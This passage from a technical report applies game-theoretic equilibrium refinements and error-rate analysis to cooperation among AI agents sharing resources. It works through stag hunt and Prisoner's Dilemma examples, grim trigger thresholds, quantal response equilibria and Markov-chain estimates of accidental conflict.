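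The stag hunt's third equilibrium, in which each agent joins with probability 4/5, also passes the test. Each agent already plays both actions with positive probability, and both are best replies, so the equilibrium serves as its own sequence of perturbed plans. All three of the stag hunt's equilibria therefore pass.

In a one-shot game with two players, an equilibrium passes the test exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. If strategy $a$ never gives a higher payoff than $b$ and sometimes gives a lower one, then $a$ is worse than $b$ whenever the opponent plays every action with positive probability. For the converse, van Damme uses the fact that an undominated strategy is a best reply to some opponent strategy $\sigma$ that gives every action positive probability. In equilibrium it is also a best reply to the opponent's actual strategy $s$, so it is a best reply to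 the mixture $(1-\epsilon)s + \epsilon\sigma$ for every $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, these mixtures provide the vanishing mistakes that the definition requires.

With three or more players, an equilibrium must still avoid dominated strategies to pass Selten's test, but that is no longer enough. An undominated strategy may be a best reply only to correlated mistakes by the other players, and Selten's test assumes that players make mistakes independently.

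For example, suppose agent A shares a server with B and C, which both have good reason to keep to their shares. A can reserve one of two kinds of spare capacity at the same price. Single cover is worth 1 to A if exactly one of the others overuses the server, and double cover is worth 1 if both do. If nobody errs, neither is useful, so A loses nothing by choosing double cover, and that choice is part of an equilibrium. Double cover isn't dominated, because it's better than single cover when both of the others overuse. But with independent errors at rate ε, exactly one of them overuses with probability $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ and both do with probability $\epsilon^2$. At ε = 1%, these probabilities are 1.98% and 0.01%. Double cover does worse at every small ε, so the equilibrium fails this test.

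Now suppose B and C run on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, as estimated earlier from repeated runs. Both then err in about 0.70% of rounds and exactly one errs in about 0.59%, which makes double cover the better choice. So for agents built on a shared model, the standard test, which assumes independent errors, can reject an arrangement that suits their actual errors. A correlation of 0.7 is only just above the threshold for this, which is 2/3 as ε goes to zero, and the estimate may well be too high for rare slips.

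### Proper equilibrium

An equilibrium needs only one pattern of mistakes to pass this test, so it can pass with a rather implausible one. In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), Myerson proposed a stronger requirement, that agents make mistakes that are worse for them much less often than milder ones.

Let η be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose every agent plays every action with positive probability. The agents' strategies are η-proper if, whenever action $a$ gives an agent a lower payoff than action $b$ against the others' strategies, the agent plays $a$ at most η times as often as $b$. With η = 0.01, an agent plays its second-best action at most 1% as often as its best, and its third-best at most 1% as often as its second-best. A proper equilibrium is a limit of η-proper strategies as η goes to zero. Every finite game has one, and every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand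 perfect.

Myerson's example has three actions, and both agents always receive the same payoff. The payoffs below come from Dán's (2025) lecture slides in *Computational Game Theory*.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **B** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without the disastrous third actions B and R, T would weakly dominate M and L would weakly dominate C, so the good outcome (T, L) would pass the test and the poor outcome (M, C) would fail. B never yields a higher payoff than M, and R never yields a higher payoff than C, so adding them shouldn't change the result.

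It does, though. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, give a pattern of mistakes that lets (M, C) through: each agent plays its middle action with probability $1-2\epsilon$ and each of the other two with probability ε. The row agent's expected payoffs are then

$$T:\ \epsilon - 9\epsilon = -8\epsilon, \qquad M:\ -7\epsilon, \qquad B:\ -7-2\epsilon.$$

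M is the best of these at every ε, and by symmetry C is the best choice for the column agent. Both agents stick with an outcome that pays 0 when they could have had 1, because T is slightly worse than M if the partner slips into R.

The poor outcome survives only because R is as common a mistake as L. If the column agent plays L with probability $p$ and R with probability $r$, the row agent's expected payoff is $p-9r$ from T and $-7r$ from M, so T is better whenever $p > 2r$. When the row agent almost certainly plays M, playing L by mistake barely lowers the column agent's payoff, while playing R by mistake lowers it by about 7. Properness therefore requires $r \le \eta p$, and for any η below 1/2 the row agent prefers T. This rules out the poor outcome and leaves (T, L) as the only proper equilibrium.

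So whether the agents could get stuck at 0 depends on the ratio of disastrous mistakes to mild ones. The payoff-scaling experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that ratio to be low in AI agents.

Training could affect how often agents make disastrous mistakes. Garrido-Merchán points out that two standard ways of exploring during reinforcement learning correspond to the two tests. An agent that occasionally picks an action uniformly at random makes disastrous mistakes as often as mild ones, which is the pattern under which (M, C) survives. An agent that picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated payoffs makes worse mistakes less often, as properness requires. Language models also sample using an exponential rule, but they apply it to possible next words scored by likelihood, not to actions scored by payoff. Sampling alone therefore gives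 no reason to expect their disastrous mistakes to be rarer than mild ones.

### Games with several moves

When a game has several moves, an analyst has to decide where mistakes happen. In a normal-form perfect equilibrium, an agent errs by picking the wrong complete plan, which it then carries out without further error. In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, which was Selten's main concern, agents err separately at each move, as if a different agent with the same goals made each decision.

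Errors in whole plans can support some strange equilibria. In an example from van Damme, agent 1 can stop, which gives each agent 2, or continue. If it continues, the two agents choose simultaneously and receive the payoffs below. (Van Damme leaves the last payoff as any number above 1, and 3 will do.)

| | Agent 2 plays l | Agent 2 plays r |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays t** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

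Agent 1 does better with t whatever agent 2 does. If play continues, agent 2 should therefore expect t and play l, and agent 1 should continue because it can foresee a payoff of 3. In another equilibrium, agent 1 stops because agent 2 plans to play r. If errors affect whole plans, this equilibrium passes the test as long as "continue, then b" is more than half as common a mistake as "continue, then t", because r then gives agent 2 a higher payoff than l. If errors occur independently at each move, it fails, because agent 1 would almost always play t after continuing by mistake.

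Game theorists usually treat this as a defect of the whole-plan version, since the surviving equilibrium isn't even subgame perfect. It's less clearly a defect for AI agents, because an agent that misread its instructions at the start will probably act on the same misreading at its next move, and a partner that sees a strange first move has some reason to expect a strange second one. Errors at each move better model execution errors such as a garbled request, while errors in whole plans seem closer to a perception error at the outset.

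Extensive-form perfection also raises the question of whether an agent should allow for its own future mistakes. In another of van Damme's examples, with a story added here, an agent can do a job itself or hand it to a partner. If the partner does it correctly, the agent gets 1 and the partner gets 2. If the agent does it correctly, each gets 1. If whoever does the job botches it, both get nothing. Suppose the agent botches jobs with probability 2% and the partner with probability 1%. The agent's expected payoff is 0.99 if it hands the job over and 0.98 if it does the job itself, so it should hand the job over. This remains true as both error rates go to zero, provided the agent's rate stays higher, so handing over is extensive-form perfect.

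Van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984 for players that worry more about others' mistakes than about their own. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each agent's choice at every move is optimal given the others' possible mistakes, assuming it will make none itself from then on. Under this assumption, the agent above would value doing the job at 1 and handing it over at 0.99, so it would keep the job.

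The main argument for the quasi-perfect version, as Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, is that the extensive-form version can select dominated strategies. In an example from Jean-François Mertens, two players vote in secret on which of them will do an effortless job, which gives each of them a payoff of 1 if done correctly and 0 otherwise. If both vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for itself, a random draw decides. If each votes for the other, somebody else who cannot fail does it. A player that is sure to do the job correctly never loses by voting for itself, and sometimes gains. Yet in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other, because at least one must think itself no more reliable than its rival.

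Mertens took this as a reason to prefer quasi-perfection. But voting for oneself is dominant only for a player that can be sure it will do the job correctly, and an agent with a measured error rate of 2% can't be. If its partner's error rate is 1%, voting for the partner seems sensible. Allowing for an agent's own mistakes therefore seems right for deployed agents, at least when someone has measured their error rates. Quasi-perfection fits better when the owner can check and correct the agent's later moves before they take effect.

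Proper equilibrium makes part of this choice unnecessary. Van Damme showed that an equilibrium that is proper when mistakes apply to whole plans leads to a quasi-perfect outcome in every sequential game with those plans and payoffs. Properness therefore rules out the strange equilibrium above, in which agent 1 stops. But it doesn't make an agent allow for its own later slips. That requires applying properness move by move.

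### How hard these equilibria are to compute

An analyst can do all this by hand for two agents with a few actions. Larger cases are harder, and several results from 2025 and 2026 show where the difficulty arises.

Anagnostides and colleagues studied potential games, in which a single function tracks what any agent gains when it alone changes its action. Both games used throughout this report are potential games, as are standard models of congestion on shared resources. In potential games, finding a pure (non-randomised) trembling-hand perfect or proper equilibrium is exactly as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium. In some symmetric congestion games, such as those where every agent chooses a route through the same network, an efficient method finds a pure perfect equilibrium.

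Deciding whether a given set of actions is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard, even with three agents that always receive identical payoffs, so it is widely believed that no efficient method works in every case. Finding some perfect equilibrium of such a game is easy if the payoffs are written out in full, because one can perturb the game slightly and take the combination of actions with the highest payoff. But the owners of deployed agents usually have an arrangement already and want to know whether it passes the test, which is the harder problem. With only two agents in a one-shot game, they can instead check for weak dominance, which standard linear programming does quickly.

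Setting ε to a small number such as one in a million and solving the perturbed game is unreliable once agents randomise. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that even in three-agent potential games, the solution can be far from every exact perfect equilibrium unless ε is doubly exponentially small, on the order of $1/2^{2^n}$ for a game whose size grows with $n$. At $n = 10$ that is about $10^{-308}$. Exact methods instead treat ε as a symbol and compare payoffs as polynomials in it.

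An analyst also can't count on agents to find perfect equilibria by themselves. In some games, agents that take turns switching to their current best reply reach a Nash equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, while in other games the reverse is true.

The number of complete plans in a game grows quickly with the number of decisions. An agent that faces 20 yes-or-no decisions has $2^{20}$ plans, or about a million. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) avoids listing them by describing strategies through sequences of actions. Proper equilibrium seemed even harder to compute, because the usual method ranks every plan by its payoff. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, avoided this ranking and proved that finding a proper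 equilibrium of a sequential game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, which had been an open question for almost two decades. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, even with two agents, in a broader class of games where each agent chooses a point in a region bounded by linear constraints.

The most encouraging results are for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gives an efficient exact method for computing equilibria that satisfy the move-by-move version of properness, and lists eight related refinements for which such a method already existed. These results don't carry over directly to cooperation problems, which are not zero-sum.

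### What the test can do for AI agents

The test is most useful for exposing responses to errors that seem sound only because no agent expects to use them. Tit-for-tat is the best-known example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, two agents that both play tit-for-tat are in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. Suppose one of them defects by mistake at δ = 0.9. If its partner copies the defection, as tit-for-tat requires, the two alternate between exploiting and being exploited, and the partner's stream of 5, 0, 5, 0, ... is worth $5/(1-0.81) \approx 26.3$. If the partner cooperates instead, both return to cooperation and its stream is worth 30. The partner does better by not retaliating, and the same holds at every δ above 2/3. (Selten's definition covers finite games, but the check at each move is the same.) The pair therefore fails the test, which matters in practice because the first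 real error would put one agent in the partner's position.

One respectable defence of the test doesn't involve mistakes. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) derived both perfect and proper equilibrium from a theory of how a cautious player makes decisions. Such a player acts on its main expectation about the others but never rules anything out, and it uses the less likely possibilities to break ties. In the file example, an agent that expects its partner to keep a copy is indifferent between keeping and deleting its own, so a cautious agent keeps it. Owners can reasonably want their agents to be this cautious even if nobody has seen a partner lose a file. Zhang and colleagues also defend refinements on practical grounds, citing three earlier studies in which refinements led to better strategies.

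Critics object that the test requires players to treat each of a player's strange moves as a passing lapse, however many there have been, and to expect sensible play from then on. Van Damme reports the economist Ken Binmore's complaint that real players depart from perfect rationality in systematic ways, which theorists should model explicitly. The objection is even stronger for AI agents, whose failures on benchmarks are mostly concentrated in particular tasks. If an agent overuses a resource because it misread the format of a quota page, its partners should expect the same overuse next round. A surprising move may also be deliberate, and the test gives partners no way to weigh that possibility.

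Even if we accept the test, we can't conclude much from a pass. Vanishingly rare errors can decide an agent's choice only when it would otherwise be indifferent, and most arrangements that owners care about will presumably give their agents a definite reason to comply. In the stag hunt, both the cooperative outcome and mutual caution pass. In congestion games, Anagnostides and colleagues found that the known lower bounds on how bad the worst equilibrium can be relative to the best available outcome still hold if we count only perfect or proper equilibria.

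Grim trigger also passes this test for any δ above 1/2, even though the first error ends cooperation permanently. Complying is strictly better before the first defection and defecting is strictly better afterwards, so sufficiently rare errors don't change any player's best choice.

An arrangement can also pass this test but fail on incentives at the agents' actual error rate. In the example with two copies of a file, if keeping a copy now lowers an agent's payoff by 0.005 per round, the equilibrium in which only one agent keeps a copy becomes strict. It passes because the agent that deletes its copy gets 1 instead of 0.995, and the agent that keeps its copy gets 0.995 instead of 0. But if the keeper loses its copy by mistake in 1% of rounds, the other agent gets an average of only 0.99 by relying on it, and would do better to keep its own copy.

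## Second test: the error rate the agents actually have

The second test holds ε at the agents' actual error rate, such as 1% or 5%, instead of shrinking it to zero. The analyst calculates each agent's expected payoff with errors included and checks whether any agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. When every action can happen by mistake, play can reach any history, so a bad response to any history lowers an agent's expected payoff. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that a Nash equilibrium of such a game can't rely on threats that an agent wouldn't carry out.

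### Grim trigger with execution errors

Suppose two agents play grim trigger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In every round, each agent independently takes the opposite of its intended action with probability ε. Each agent sees both actions but not what the other intended.

While both intend to cooperate, an agent's expected payoff per round is

$$3(1-\epsilon)^2 + 5\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon^2 = 3-\epsilon-\epsilon^2.$$

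After the first defection both intend to defect, and it is

$$(1-\epsilon)^2 + 5\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + 3\epsilon^2 = 1+3\epsilon-\epsilon^2.$$

The difference is $2-4\epsilon$ per round. Cooperation lasts into the next round only if neither agent slips, which has probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$. So the total value of still being in the cooperative phase, $G$, satisfies

$$G = 2-4\epsilon+\delta(1-\epsilon)^2G \quad\Rightarrow\quad G=\frac{2-4\epsilon}{1-\delta(1-\epsilon)^2}.$$

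Now suppose one agent plans to defect this round. Its expected payoff for the round becomes $5(1-\epsilon)^2+4\epsilon(1-\epsilon) = 5-6\epsilon+\epsilon^2$, a gain of $(2-\epsilon)(1-2\epsilon)$. But cooperation now survives only if this agent cooperates by mistake and the other doesn't slip. The probability of survival therefore falls from $(1-\epsilon)^2$ to $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, a drop of $(1-\epsilon)(1-2\epsilon)$. Defecting doesn't pay if

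$$(2-\epsilon)(1-2\epsilon) \le \delta(1-\epsilon)(1-2\epsilon)\,G.$$

Cancelling $1-2\epsilon$, which is positive for any error rate below one half, and substituting for $G$ gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{2-\epsilon}{(1-\epsilon)(4-7\epsilon+\epsilon^2)}.$$

(It is enough to check a single planned defection, because with discounting, if no single departure from a strategy pays, no series of them does. Once the conflict has begun, planning to defect is always best, since nothing an agent does can end it.)

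| Error rate | Smallest δ that sustains grim trigger | Average round of the first slip |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | never |
| **0.1%** | 0.50 | 500 |
| **1%** | 0.51 | 50 |
| **5%** | 0.56 | 10 |
| **10%** | 0.64 | 5.3 |
| **15%** | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| **20%** | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| **25%** | none | 2.3 |

The last column is $1/(1-(1-\epsilon)^2)$ and assumes the interaction goes on long enough. The required δ reaches 1 at an error rate of about 24.7%, and above that grim trigger is not an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Errors raise the threshold mainly because they reduce what a defector gives up. At a 20% error rate, cooperation has only a 64% chance of surviving a round in which both agents comply, so there isn't much future cooperation to lose.

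At the error rates owners hope for, the threshold hardly changes. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) reports a similar result for a wide class of cooperative strategies that respond to several past rounds. It finds that when errors are vanishingly rare, almost all of these strategies remain approximate Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain much by deviating.

So agents still have ample incentive to follow grim trigger, but the cooperation it supports soon ends. The average payoff also falls as agents become more patient. At a 1% error rate, grim trigger's discounted average payoff per round is 2.69 at δ = 0.9, 1.69 at δ = 0.99 and 1.12 at δ = 0.999, compared with 1.03 for permanent defection. Agents that share a server every few seconds for months therefore pass the incentive test by the widest margin but gain almost nothing over permanent defection. This is a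 strong reason to prefer strategies that forgive.

Slow responses can matter more than errors. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a delayed grim trigger, which reacts to play from two rounds ago. Without errors, this strategy requires δ above the square root of the usual threshold, or about 0.71 in this game. Prompt punishment requires a δ that high only when the error rate is nearly 14%. An owner whose agent reads the server log a round late may gain more from fixing the delay than from reducing a 2% error rate.

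### A test with people

Fudenberg and colleagues ran an experiment with one condition in which errors alone should have eliminated the cooperative equilibrium. Pairs of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating meant paying a cost $c$ to give the partner a benefit $b$. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. The players knew these probabilities. They learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

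For these payoffs, a planned defection saves $c(1-2\epsilon)$ and each cooperative round is worth $(b-c)(1-2\epsilon)$ more than a round of conflict. The grim trigger condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)^2+(1-\epsilon)(1-2\epsilon)(b/c-1)}.$$

With $b/c = 1.5$ and no errors, the threshold is 2/3, well below 7/8. An error rate of 1/8 raises it to 0.91, so grim trigger fails, and Fudenberg and colleagues report that always defecting is then the only Nash equilibrium. With $b/c = 2$ and the same error rate, the threshold is only 0.70.

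People cooperated 32% of the time at a ratio of 1.5, and 49% to 61% of the time at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. Higher ratios make cooperation more attractive anyway, so some increase was to be expected. But the largest rise came between 1.5 and 2, where the cooperative equilibrium appears, and cooperation rates at 2.5 and 4 did not differ significantly. The test seems to have identified a real boundary, though not a sharp one, since people still cooperated about a third of the time when no equilibrium supported it.

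Actual cooperation also didn't fall steadily as the error rate rose. At a ratio of 4, it was 78% without errors, 82% at an error rate of 1/16 and 59% at 1/8. Most of the cooperative players were slower to punish than grim trigger, which probably explains why the lower error rate had so little effect.

### The stag hunt with fixed errors

In the stag hunt, joining is worthwhile as long as the partner joins at least 4/5 of the time, so cooperation doesn't depend on a threat. If the partner always intends to join, joining is still worthwhile when mistakes stop the partner from doing so in up to 20% of rounds.

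The agent's own errors don't change this limit. If it also carries out the wrong action with probability ε, the difference in expected payoff between intending to join and intending to play safe is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, so it shrinks but keeps its sign.

This condition has no discount factor because cooperation here doesn't depend on future rounds. A slip also does much less damage than under grim trigger, because an agent that joins alone gets 0 instead of 5 that round, and both agents can join again in the next one. At a 5% error rate, two agents that always intend to join get an average of $0.95 \times 4.75 + 0.05 \times 4 \approx 4.71$ each.

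Mutual caution survives higher error rates. When both agents intend to play safe, joining would be the better choice only if the partner joined by mistake more than 80% of the time.

### When errors depend on their cost

The 20% limit assumes that an agent errs equally often whatever an error costs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an alternative in which players choose better actions more often, but not always, and allow for the same tendency in others. In the usual version, called logit, an agent takes action $a$ with probability

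$$\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ given how the other agents actually play, errors included. The precision λ measures how sharply the agent responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it almost always takes the best action. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that reproduces itself when every agent responds in this way.

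This is the exponential exploration rule from reinforcement learning mentioned earlier. Its temperature sets how randomly an agent chooses, and λ is the inverse of that temperature. Garrido-Merchán points out that if agents train against each other at a fixed temperature, the point where their behaviour stops changing is a quantal response equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, let each agent join with probability $p$. Joining pays $5p$ and playing safe pays 4, so an equilibrium requires

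$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(5p-4)}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{5p-4}.$$

For $p$ above 4/5, the expression on the right is smallest at $p \approx 0.946$, where λ is about 3.92. If the agents' precision λ is below this, no equilibrium exists in which they usually join. The highest error rate at which joining can last is therefore about 5.4%, roughly a quarter of the limit for fixed errors.

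| Precision λ | Error rate with a partner that always joins | Error rate of two such agents at the cooperative solution |
|---|---|---|
| **3.5** | 2.9% | no such solution |
| **3.92** | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| **4** | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| **5** | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| **6** | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The limit is lower because each agent's errors weaken the other's reason to join. Two agents with λ = 3.5 would each fail to join 2.9% of the time if their partner always joined. A partner that fails that often makes joining less attractive, so the rate rises to 4.8%. If the agents keep adjusting to each other, the rate climbs to 6.5%, 8.7%, 12.1%, 20.0% and 50%, and one step later they play safe more than 99% of the time.

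This could easily mislead an owner who tests an agent against a scripted partner that always joins. Two agents that each show an error rate of 2.9% in that test would stop cooperating altogether, even though that rate is well below the 20% limit.

The cautious solution remains even above a precision of 3.92. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, shows that in most games a single branch of solutions runs from completely random play to one particular Nash equilibrium. In this stag hunt the branch leads to mutual caution, and at λ = 1 the agents on it already join only about 2% of the time. The cooperative solution lies on a separate branch, so agents that start out random and slowly become more precise can't reach it smoothly. The branch from random play leads to the less risky equilibrium here, but Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) found in *Quantal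 response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that it doesn't always do so.

Making errors rarer when they lose more payoff has the opposite effect on grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, an unprovoked defection gains 2 now but forfeits future cooperation worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, a net loss of 16. Failing to join a reliable partner in the stag hunt loses only 1. Logit agents precise enough to sustain joining in the stag hunt would therefore almost never defect by mistake under grim trigger, and cooperation could last almost indefinitely instead of about 50 rounds.

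We need evidence to tell which assumption fits AI agents. The payoff-scaling experiments described earlier give little support to the logit rule, because errors didn't fall nearly as steeply with the stakes as it predicts. There is also no obvious reason why a garbled request or a misread file should become less likely when the stakes are higher.

The stag hunt result, though, depends on whether an agent fails to join more often as its partner becomes less reliable. An analyst can test this with scripted partners that join 100%, 95% and 90% of the time. With these partners, a logit agent with λ = 4 would fail to join 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9% of the time. If the agent's failure rate is the same with all three, the 20% limit applies.

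A good fit to a single set of results would prove little, because the general form of the theory can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any one-shot game unless the analyst adds further assumptions (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*). Estimating λ in one game and testing whether it predicts errors in another is much more informative.

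### How errors can stabilise cooperation

Errors can also protect cooperation when strategies change over time, for example because owners copy the agents that seem to do best. Without errors, unconditional cooperators earn as much as the grim-trigger agents around them, so they can become common by chance, a process called drift. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, permanent defectors can move in and exploit them.

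*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes the same path out of tit-for-tat and a path back. Among permanent defectors, an agent that defects first and then copies its partner does no worse than the rest. When enough agents do this, a strategy that opens with two rounds of cooperation can spread. In error-free simulations with 512 and 1,024 agents, the population kept cycling between cooperation and defection.

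A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no strategy that avoids randomising is evolutionarily stable when agents make no errors.

The problem is worse if keeping an unused response lowers a player's payoff. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) subtracts a cost from players' payoffs for every internal state their strategy needs. Grim trigger then fails at any positive cost, because a player can delete the punishment state without affecting play. An owner who shortens an agent's instructions to save money might likewise delete the rule about retaliation after seeing that the agent never uses it. Full cooperation can survive these costs if the players open with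 a few rounds of mutual defection, which use the punishment states. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, the paper's formula allows a cost of up to 1/3 per state, with two or three opening rounds of mutual defection.

Errors provide this testing even when no agent defects deliberately. At δ = 0.9 and a 1% error rate, a grim-trigger agent playing against other grim-trigger agents expects a total payoff of 26.9. An unconditional cooperator in the same population does equally well until the first error, but then gets about 0.04 per round, compared with 1.03 for a grim-trigger agent, which lowers its expected total to 25.4. Unconditional cooperators therefore become rarer instead of spreading by drift.

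The protection weakens as agents become more reliable. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same gap is only 0.18 out of nearly 30, and chance may well outweigh it in a small population.

Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that when there is always some chance of a mistake, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, and so does grim trigger when δ is above the threshold for its error rate.

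But always defecting also meets this condition, so errors protect mutual defection from drift as well. When errors occur, bad responses lower an agent's payoff, whether or not those responses support cooperation.

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) simulated one agent learning by trial and error to play against a grim-trigger partner. Without errors, the agent learned grim trigger at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.2. When the partner made errors 1% of the time, the agent still learned grim trigger at 0.9, but at 0.2 it learned to defect, which was the better reply. The partner's errors sometimes restarted cooperation, so the agent could keep comparing its options.

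Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, came to the more hopeful conclusion that rare mistakes favour cooperation over defection. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains the argument with agents that alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, and defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. If agents never made mistakes, no rare alternative would do better. But mistakes eventually break the pattern, and a new strategy can take advantage of this. It behaves like the others until the break, then cooperates once as a signal. If the partner also cooperates, both keep cooperating; otherwise the new strategy defects forever like the rest. It does just as well against the old strategy and much better against copies of itself, so it spreads.

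The general proof uses the same idea. As Bernergård (2010) summarises it in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, the proof considers the history after which a strategy does worst. If play after that history is inefficient, a mutant can propose cooperation there and behave identically after every other history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single outcome gives the highest total payoff, any stable strategy must then be fully cooperative.

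This seems to contradict Boyd's result about always defecting, but the two models treat the cost of the signal differently. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that players care only about their long-run average payoff, so one wasted round costs nothing. With discounting it does cost something, and newcomers must meet each other often enough to recover it. Suppose grim-trigger agents enter a population of permanent defectors and make up a share $m$ of it. Without errors, they do better than the defectors when

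$$m\frac{3}{1-\delta}+(1-m)\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > m\left(5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)+\frac{1-m}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $m > (1-\delta)/(3\delta-1)$. The share must exceed 5.9% at δ = 0.9 but only 0.5% at δ = 0.99. So always defecting is stable against a sufficiently small group, as Boyd found, but among very patient agents that group has to be tiny.

Maskin's example of a strategy that survives mistakes is win-stay, lose-shift, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates whenever both agents took the same action last round. It doesn't deter defection with the payoffs used here. An agent that deliberately defects gains 2, then loses 2 in the next round, when both agents defect, so it comes out ahead at every δ below 1. If agents make no errors, a version with two rounds of punishment deters defection when $2\delta+2\delta^2 \ge 2$, which requires δ of at least about 0.62.

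*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (2007) confirms that errors can make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost. The upper limit probably exists because, when cooperation is very valuable, retaliating after an accident wastes so much that unconditional cooperators do better.

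According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022), when errors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable if both players move at once, but no cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round is stable if they take turns. Agents that hand work back and forth are closer to taking turns.

The benefit can disappear when players have more than two choices. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated players that could transfer any amount to a partner instead of just cooperating or defecting. Cooperative strategies spread at first, then drifted towards slightly different versions that others could exploit, and cooperation collapsed. Adding mistakes didn't prevent the collapse. On the shared server, an agent can exceed its share by 1% or by 40%, so this model may describe the server better than a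 two-action game does.

Cooperation fell as the error rate rose in the simulations of *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026), which followed 100 evolving agents for 150 generations. The average cooperation rate was 84% without errors, 82% at a 2% error rate, 79% at 5%, 74% at 10% and 55% at 20%. Each figure is an average of eight runs, and the runs differed widely at the 20% error rate.

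## Estimating how often accidental conflict starts and how long it lasts

Agents playing grim trigger can have every incentive to cooperate and still spend most of their time in conflict. The share of time agents spend in conflict depends on three numbers: how often they make errors, how often a partner retaliates after an error, and how long the resulting dispute lasts.

Take two agents that each err with probability ε per round. When errors are rare, one or the other slips in about 2ε of rounds. If the partner retaliates with probability $r$, a pair at peace starts a new dispute in about $2\epsilon r$ of its rounds. If a dispute lasts $L$ rounds on average, the pair spends $2\epsilon rL$ rounds in dispute for every round at peace, so the share of all rounds in dispute is

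$$\frac{2\epsilon rL}{1+2\epsilon rL}.$$

If ε = 1%, half of all slips trigger retaliation, and disputes last four rounds, a pair starts one dispute per 100 peaceful rounds and spends about 4% of its time in dispute. Of the three numbers, the dispute length $L$ usually matters most, because it can range from one round to forever depending on how the agents respond to each other.

### A pair of agents as a Markov chain

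For simple strategies we can calculate $r$ and $L$ instead of guessing them. After each round, a pair of agents is in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD. The first letter is the first agent's action (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the second is its partner's. If both agents choose their next actions based only on the last round, the sequence of states is a Markov chain, meaning that each state depends only on the one before it and on chance.

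Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat with ε = 1%. After CC, both try to cooperate, and both succeed with probability $0.99^2 = 98.01\%$. After CD, the first agent tries to copy the second's defection and the second tries to copy the first's cooperation, so the next state is DC unless one of them makes an error. Working through all four states gives this table.

| State this round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
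|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| **CD** | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| **DC** | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| **DD** | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

The long-run shares of time the pair spends in the four states are the shares that another round of play leaves unchanged. Each column here adds up to 100%, so if the pair has a 25% chance of being in each state, it has the same chances one round later. In the long run, the pair therefore spends 25% of its time in each state.

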